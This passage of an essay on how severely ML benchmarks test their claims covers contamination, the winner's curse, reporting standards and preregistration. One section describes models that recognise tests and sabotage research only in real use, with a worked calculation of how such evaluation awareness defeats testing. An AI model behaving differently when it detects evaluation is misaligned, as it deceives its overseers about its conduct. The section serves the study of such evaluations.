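A benchmark of another type is more likely than new items of the same type to expose narrow preparation. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that models trained on text selected for its similarity to benchmarks matched a strong competitor with 55% of the computing power, but that selecting text for just one benchmark often lowered scores on others. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers kept four whole benchmarks out of their development decisions, each matching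 a broad ability they were aiming for. Holding out whole benchmarks extends the structural condition from test items to types of test.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because something about the situation indicates that it is a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) discusses this problem in tests of whether AI models would sabotage research, and distinguishes two sources of such "evaluation awareness". The task itself may look suspicious, for example because the stakes are higher than a model would normally face, or the environment may look artificial. To tell these apart, the researchers collected records of models at work on real tasks and compared them with the test runs.

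A task that looks suspicious in a test would look equally suspicious in real use, so if models face the same tasks in both, their behaviour in tests can still be representative. An artificial environment is a more serious problem because it exists only in the test.

Suppose a model would sabotage 5% of its real tasks. If it behaved the same way in tests, the chance of seeing no sabotage in 200 test runs would be about 0.00004. But if it detects 99% of test runs and never sabotages those, the chance is about 0.9. The claim that it sabotages fewer than 5% of real tasks then passes with a severity of about 0.1. If it detects every test run, severity is zero however many runs there are. New test items alone do not help, because they usually share the environment from which the model detects the test.

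### Further assumptions behind the ImageNet results

Freiesleben and Zezulka show for ImageNet that it takes two more steps to get from a sound estimate of the expected score to the claim that computers have become better at classifying images in general.

Freiesleben and Zezulka call the first of these extrapolation, which requires results to hold on other data sets and under other ways of scoring. They cite a study in which 16 ImageNet models ranked in almost the same order on other image-classification tasks. However, slightly corrupting the images sharply lowers absolute accuracy, and the gains from one model to the next shrink when experts allow several correct labels per image.

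The other step, conceptualization, requires that the benchmark capture the essentials of the task. Whether it does is largely a matter of argument and cannot be settled by collecting new photographs. ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover a wide range of objects, but the organizers added 90 breeds of dog to make the contest harder. They also left out images whose labels the workers could not agree on, which may include some of the hardest to classify.

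If progress had been confined to ImageNet, the models would probably have ranked quite differently on other data sets. They did not, so the claim that better ImageNet models are better at classifying images has passed a fairly severe test. Several tests have contradicted the further claim that these models make equally few errors on other data sets.

Negative claims need the same scrutiny. In the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out, using 15 years of interviews with over 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.03 for a parent losing a job. The scores could be low because life outcomes are unpredictable, but Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that they could also be low because there were too few families or because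 the interviews missed something important. The challenge can support the claim that life outcomes are unpredictable only if it would probably have produced better predictions had they been possible.

### The objection that broad claims cannot be severely tested

The philosopher John T. Roberts argues in *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety* that no high-level scientific theory can pass a severe test as Mayo defines it. Any such theory has a possible rival that makes the same predictions in every case observed so far and different predictions elsewhere. For example, gravity might follow Newton's law in our solar system but not in other parts of the universe. If so, every test in the solar system would still have favoured Newton's law. The theory could therefore pass these tests even if it were false, so their severity is practically zero.

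Mayo largely accepts this for whole theories. In her account, a hypothesis is false if any alternative to it is true, including alternatives nobody has thought of. The 1919 eclipse photographs fitted Einstein's prediction better than Newton's, but they scarcely probed the other ways general relativity could be wrong. In her view, they severely tested only one part of the theory, the bending of light by the sun.

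She answers the objection by arguing that science can proceed piece by piece. Researchers can severely test whether a theory is free of a particular error and gradually narrow the range of theories that might be true. The philosopher Larry Laudan called this "balkanization" and thought it evaded the question of how evidence supports a whole theory.

Roberts thinks that even the pieces are hard to test. To conclude that the sun bent the starlight by the predicted amount during the eclipse, the astronomers had to assume that nothing else along the light's path, such as an unusual dust cloud, had bent it too. Nobody had severely tested that assumption. The only claim that needed little beyond reliable photographs was that certain stars appeared to have shifted, and almost nothing follows from it about general relativity. Roberts therefore suggests that severity should be relative to stated assumptions.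 He wants those assumptions to allow several independent measurements of the same quantity, which could disagree if the assumptions were wrong.

This seems the best way to understand severity in machine learning, where the calculations already depend on assumptions. A severity of 0.99 for the claim that a model's expected score exceeds 80% assumes that the test items are a fair sample. It is still useful to know that the claim would be well tested if the assumption were true, provided people can see and challenge the assumption.

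### The claim that a model can reason

Roberts' objection applies to the claim that a language model can reason, if this means that it reasons well about problems of every kind. There is always the rival explanation that the model does well on every kind of problem anyone has tried and badly on the rest. Mayo's reply suggests testing narrower claims instead, each against a particular error.

| Claim | An error that could produce the same score | A test likely to expose it |
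|---|---|---|
| The model solves new problems like those in the benchmark | It memorised the answers | Newly written problems |
| It can handle harder arithmetic | The problems contain only convenient numbers | The same problems with larger numbers |
| It reasons better than an older model | It has practised this type of question more | The same practice for both models |
| It can solve other kinds of multi-step problem | Its gains are confined to one benchmark | A different benchmark of suitable difficulty |

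Success on many reasoning benchmarks may not reflect a general ability, because larger models tend to do better at most things. Scores on two benchmarks would therefore rise together even if only one of them measured reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines this problem. Psychologists often infer an underlying ability from correlations between people's scores on different tests, but when researchers apply the same method to language models, the main "ability" they find is often little more than model size. Kearns proposes a method that accounts for size separately. In a comparison using public leaderboard results, it predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original set more accurately than an existing method that extracts abilities without separating out size.

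People who say that a model can reason often mean only that it can solve some problems that require several steps. This claim is much easier to test severely, because it needs only a few successes on new problems that a model could hardly solve by guessing, recall or a known shortcut. For example, Phi-2's score on the newly written GSM1k problems is good evidence that it could work through some unfamiliar word problems, even though its score on the older ones was inflated. Neither score is much evidence of how it would do on other kinds of reasoning.

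## What a benchmark report must disclose for its severity to be judged

Most people learn how good a new model is from the company that built it. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the announcements of 139 models that eleven leading builders released in 2025, and found that they highlighted results on 231 benchmarks. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were each used by only one builder, and 38.5% appeared with just one model. Even the most popular, the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, so readers often had no common test for comparing two models.

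Builders also disagreed about what the same benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a test of coding. Others listed it under reasoning or agents. xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba sometimes filed it under "text". A new label changes the claim that the score has to support. Builders had also wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used to test their own models, and more than half of these came out in 2025.

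Baack and colleagues consider it unlikely that companies highlight everything they test internally, and leaving results out can matter a great deal. Suppose two models are equally good, and their scores on 30 benchmarks differ only by independent chance errors. Either developer then has about a 98% chance of finding ten benchmarks on which its model leads. If the developer had named ten benchmarks beforehand, the chance of leading on all of them would have been about one in a thousand, but the announcement would look the same.

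The study's findings describe only what companies advertise. It left out technical papers and model cards, which describe a model's tests and risks in more detail, so companies may report more than the study found. Some benchmarks may also be rare because they test something that few models do.

### Disclosures and the errors they rule out

An announcement often gives only a model's scores. The table lists what else a reader needs to judge severity.

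| What to disclose | Condition it bears on | Error a reader cannot otherwise rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The exact claim | Epistemic | The score supports a narrow claim, but the developer is making a broad one. |
| The result that would have counted against it | Epistemic | The developer would have declared success whatever the score. |
| Every version tried, and what the developer learned from each | Both | The score is the luckiest of many, or the developer tuned the model to these items. |
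| Who had access to the items, and when | Structural | The model memorised the answers. |
| How the developer chose the final model | Both | The developer picked it for its test score, or the score belongs to a different version from the one on sale. |
| The number of items and runs, with a margin of error | Epistemic | A worse model got lucky. |
| The exact test set-up | Epistemic | The score reflects a better prompt, more tools or more attempts. |
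| Every benchmark the developer ran | Epistemic | The developer left out the tests on which the model did badly. |

A report that gives the number of versions a developer tried should also state which data each version was scored on, how precise the scores were, and whether earlier scores influenced later versions. Comparing 400 versions on a validation set has no effect on the severity of the final test if only the winner is scored on the test set. But if the developer saw 400 exact test scores, even a score of 69% on yes-or-no questions could come from guessing, as the majority-vote attack showed.

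A report must also state which sources of variation its margin of error covers. Running a model ten times on the same items shows how much its answers vary between runs, but not how it would have done on other items. The intervals in *AusClinBench*, a benchmark of Australian clinical policy, account for the choice of items but not for variation between runs. In the only repeat run, a model's results matched those of its first run on 97.2% of the answers.

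The test set-up is easy to overlook. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, choices at every stage of running a benchmark, such as prompt wording, can affect the result and make scores hard to compare. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, give an invented example in which a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions but 63.7% with extra supporting software, a longer time limit and the best of five attempts. In a real case they mention, OpenAI changed a published biology benchmark from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

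Claims that a model *cannot* do something need the same disclosures, but for these claims, more attempts make the test more severe. Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot help someone make a biological weapon because it scored badly on a test of the relevant knowledge. The low score could also come from poor prompts, or from safety training that an attacker could get around. Trying hundreds of prompts and reporting the highest score makes poor prompts a less likely explanation. For such tests, McCaslin and colleagues expect the maximum score to be informative as well as the average. They also ask developers to state how hard they tried to bypass the model's safeguards.

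### A correction for the winner's curse

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN for dealing with the winner's curse, the share of luck in the top score among several versions. In their setting, the developer leaves the language model as it is and uses software to search for a better prompt, which may include instructions and worked examples. The method has six steps:

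1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of the prompts it produced.
2. Take a pool of test items that the search never used.
3. Split the pool at random into two halves. Score every prompt on the first half, and give higher-scoring prompts more weight.
4. Score every prompt on the second half, and take the weighted average of these scores.
5. Repeat this for ten random splits and average the results.
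6. To get a margin of error, randomly reweight the items' contributions 2,000 times and see how much the result varies. The calculation counts each item's effect on the weights as well as on the final scores.

A prompt that scored well by luck on the first half gets more weight, but that luck does not affect its score on the second half. The method uses weights instead of picking one winner because the winner can change abruptly when two prompts are nearly tied. In simulations of near-ties, intervals based on a single winner contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for intervals based on weights.

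Zhang and colleagues tried SIREN on mathematics and law questions with eleven open models, two search methods and four search budgets, and compared its results with a reference value for each of the 176 combinations. The best prompt's score on the whole pool exceeded the reference by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and the search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. The best prompt's score led to the same conclusion as the reference about whether the search had improved on the default prompt in 109 combinations, and SIREN did so in 167.

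This comparison favours SIREN because the reference value uses SIREN's own weights. Those weights are nearly the same for good and bad prompts. At the setting used in the main experiments, a prompt that scores 40% gets a weight of 52.5% and one that scores 30% gets 47.5%. SIREN therefore estimates how well someone would do by picking from the shortlist almost at random, whereas most developers would use the best prompt.

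Zhang and colleagues also compared each method with the result its own rule would give on fresh data. In that comparison, the average error was 0.22 points for the best prompt's score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both were right about the default prompt in 165 of the 176 combinations. Most of the apparent correction therefore came from a change in what the number measures.

One of the models, Yi-1.5, shows the difference. It got 19.6% of the mathematics questions right with its default prompt. After one search, the best new prompt scored 21.4%, but SIREN gave 19.3%. When the researchers chose the best prompt on one half of the items and scored it on the other, the average score over ten splits was 21.1%. The best prompt was therefore probably better than the default, and luck had added only about 0.3 points to its score. A typical prompt from the shortlist was no better than the default.

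A report should therefore state whether its score describes the chosen version or the search that produced it. Someone who wants to use the chosen prompt needs a score for that prompt, while someone who plans to run the same search on another model needs a score for the search. For either score, the developer needs items that the search never used, so SIREN cannot correct a score from a test set that guided the search. Its guarantees also take the shortlist as given, and Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work.

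### Stating what would count against a claim

Developers can also choose a favourable interpretation after they see a result. McCaslin and colleagues address this in STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies while developing it. The standard is used to grade only the reporting, not the quality of the tests.

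Under STREAM, a report must at minimum state what evidence could have significantly changed its conclusions. For full credit, it must also state whether the developer registered this interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. Developers may change their interpretation if they acknowledge the change.

In the standard's example, an imaginary company sends five conditions to British and American government institutes before testing. The company will move the model to a higher risk category if at least three of the conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that it improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.

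Such a rule shows that the company could have reached the opposite conclusion, but not that it probably would have done so if the model were dangerous. If a dangerous model would meet each condition with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the rule would catch it about 84% of the time. At a probability of 0.5, the rule would catch it only half the time, and a clean result would be weak evidence of safety. A company could also register conditions that hardly any model would meet. Readers therefore need evidence of how sensitive the tests are, such as results for a model known to have the capability.

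### AusClinBench as a worked case

*AusClinBench* discloses much more about its procedure than most benchmarks do. An Australian general practitioner wrote its 142 questions about rules that doctors must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises. Thirty are public and 112 are held out. On 10 July 2026, before running any model, the author wrote down how to decide whether the leading model knows these rules well enough. Models fail if the whole 95% interval for the leading model's accuracy lies below 90%, and pass if the whole interval lies above 90%. If the interval includes 90%, the benchmark needs more questions.

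In July, the leading model's interval lay entirely below the threshold, so the verdict was that models fail. By October, a newer model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, had answered 127 of 137 scored questions correctly (92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%), which leaves the verdict undecided. For one model chosen in advance, the claim that its accuracy exceeds 90% passes with a severity of about 0.82 and the claim that it is below 95% passes with about 0.85, so neither claim is well tested.

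The author raised the threshold from 90% to 95% on 7 September, after seeing results. The author gave a clinical reason, that one wrong answer in ten is too many when a rule decides a subsidy or a vaccine. The author also discloses an interest in the outcome, since the project would continue if the verdict is that models fail, and the higher threshold makes that verdict easier to reach. The verdict is undecided under either threshold, which readers can check only because the original threshold is on record.

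The author admits two other weaknesses in the rule. The leading model has the highest of 28 noisy scores, and the rule does not correct for selecting the highest. If one other model also had a true accuracy of 90%, and their scores were independent, the severity of 0.82 would fall to about 0.67. The plan also sets no maximum number of questions. Someone who keeps adding questions until the interval clears the threshold is in the same position as the researcher who keeps collecting data until an interval excludes zero.

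The answer key may also contain errors, because nobody has independently reviewed it. If GPT-6 Astra Pro was wrongly marked correct on two questions, its interval would fall entirely below 95% and the verdict would change. The author has already found one outdated answer, on treatment after rheumatic fever, which had caused 19 of the 28 models to be marked wrong for giving the current rule. Companies sometimes continue to highlight a benchmark after such errors are reported. Baack and colleagues cite a review of Humanity's Last Exam, a popular benchmark, which found published evidence against the official answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the announcements that highlighted this benchmark came after the review.

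*AusClinBench* discloses contamination risks just as openly. In October, the author tested three Anthropic models through an ordinary subscription, which offered no way to opt out of data collection for individual questions. The author submitted all 112 held-out questions this way and therefore cannot guarantee that Anthropic will not train future models on them. This does not affect the scores of the three models, which Anthropic had already trained. The benchmark also lacks a canary string, a unique marker in the files that can reveal whether a model has trained on them.

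### The case for and against preregistration

The psychologist Daniël Lakens defends preregistration using Mayo's concept of severity. If researchers publish their plan first, others can compare it with what they report and judge how severe the test was. For example, if a researcher planned three tests with 5% error rates and reported only the significant one, readers could work out from the plan that the minimum severity was about 0.86, not 0.95.

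In *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, Rubin (2025) accepts this argument for plans that researchers treat as fixed. But leading supporters of preregistration call it "a plan, not a prison" and let researchers depart from it for good reasons. Studies in five fields suggest that about three quarters of preregistered studies depart from their plans at least once.

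Rubin's argument relies on the fact that error probabilities describe what a procedure would do over many repetitions. Suppose a researcher plans one statistical test but switches to another if the data violate the first test's assumptions. The procedure now contains two tests, and therefore two chances of error, even if the switch is reasonable and the researcher has no preferred result. Different surprises in other samples would justify different changes, so nobody knows how many tests the procedure contains or can calculate its error rate. By this argument, the problem remains even if the researcher follows the plan exactly, because different data would have led to a change.

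The researcher could forbid all changes to the plan, but would then sometimes have to use a test whose assumptions are false, which also undermines severity. Rubin concludes that severity is no easier to judge with a preregistered plan that allows changes than with no plan. He adds that a plan may discourage researchers from switching to a better test. He also argues that even a fixed plan does not help with severity as Popper measured it, because Popper's measure ignores how the researcher selected the hypothesis and the evidence.

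*AusClinBench* made the kind of change Rubin has in mind. Its scoring had marked correct answers as wrong when a model worded them differently, so the author gave nine questions a fixed list of options and reran the models on them. Every model's score rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points. The repair was reasonable, but nobody can know which questions the author would have repaired if the first results had been different.

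A dated plan does not by itself provide an error rate, as Rubin points out, but it can help readers set an upper limit on one. Suppose an evaluator could have defended any of five scoring rules, and each would wrongly pass a model 0.9% of the time. The chance that at least one of them would do so is at most 4.5%, so severity is at least 0.95 whichever rule the evaluator would have used. Lakens similarly suggests that readers consider which other analyses were defensible and what results they give. The limit holds only if the list of alternatives is complete, and a detailed plan makes that list easier to draw up.

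A fixed plan is also more realistic for benchmarks than for most psychology experiments. Rubin accepts that such plans work where testers know their procedure very well, as in industrial quality control. A developer can write the scoring program before testing, try it on an older model and publish it. If a fault appears later, the developer can score the model's saved answers under both the old and new rules and report both results.

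### A specimen report

The following invented report is about a model that got 83% of 1,000 test items right. Its developer had no separate validation set and compared 20 versions of the model on the test items.

> The developer claims that the model's expected score on questions of this kind exceeds 80%. Before testing, it registered a rule that the claim would count as well tested only if the best version scored at least 83.5%, which corresponds to a severity of 0.95. It prepared all 20 versions in advance, scored each one once on the same 1,000 items, and chose the version with the highest score, which is also the one on sale. It changed no version after seeing a score and ran no other benchmark. Two employees wrote the items after training had ended and kept them on the company's own computers, and a third checked the answers. Every version received the same prompt, had no tools and answered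 each item once. The chosen version got 830 items right. The usual 95% margin of error is 2.3 points either way, but it does not allow for the choice among 20 versions. The claim that the expected score exceeds 80% has a severity of 0.84, which is short of the standard set in advance. The claim that it exceeds 79% was severely tested, with a severity of 0.98, and the claim that it exceeds 82% was hardly tested, with a severity of 0.01. These severities assume that the items are a fair sample, that the answers are correct, that the 20 scores are independent, and, as the worst case, that every version's expected score is exactly at the limit stated in the claim. The claim that the model is better than a rival that scored 82% was poorly tested, because the best of 20 equally good versions would gain about 2.3 points by luck. The benchmark did not test whether the model can solve other kinds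 of problem, because all the items are of one kind.

The developer could test the main claim by writing another 1,000 items of the same kind and scoring only the chosen version on them. If that version scored 83% again, the claim that its expected score exceeds 80% would pass with a severity of about 0.99.
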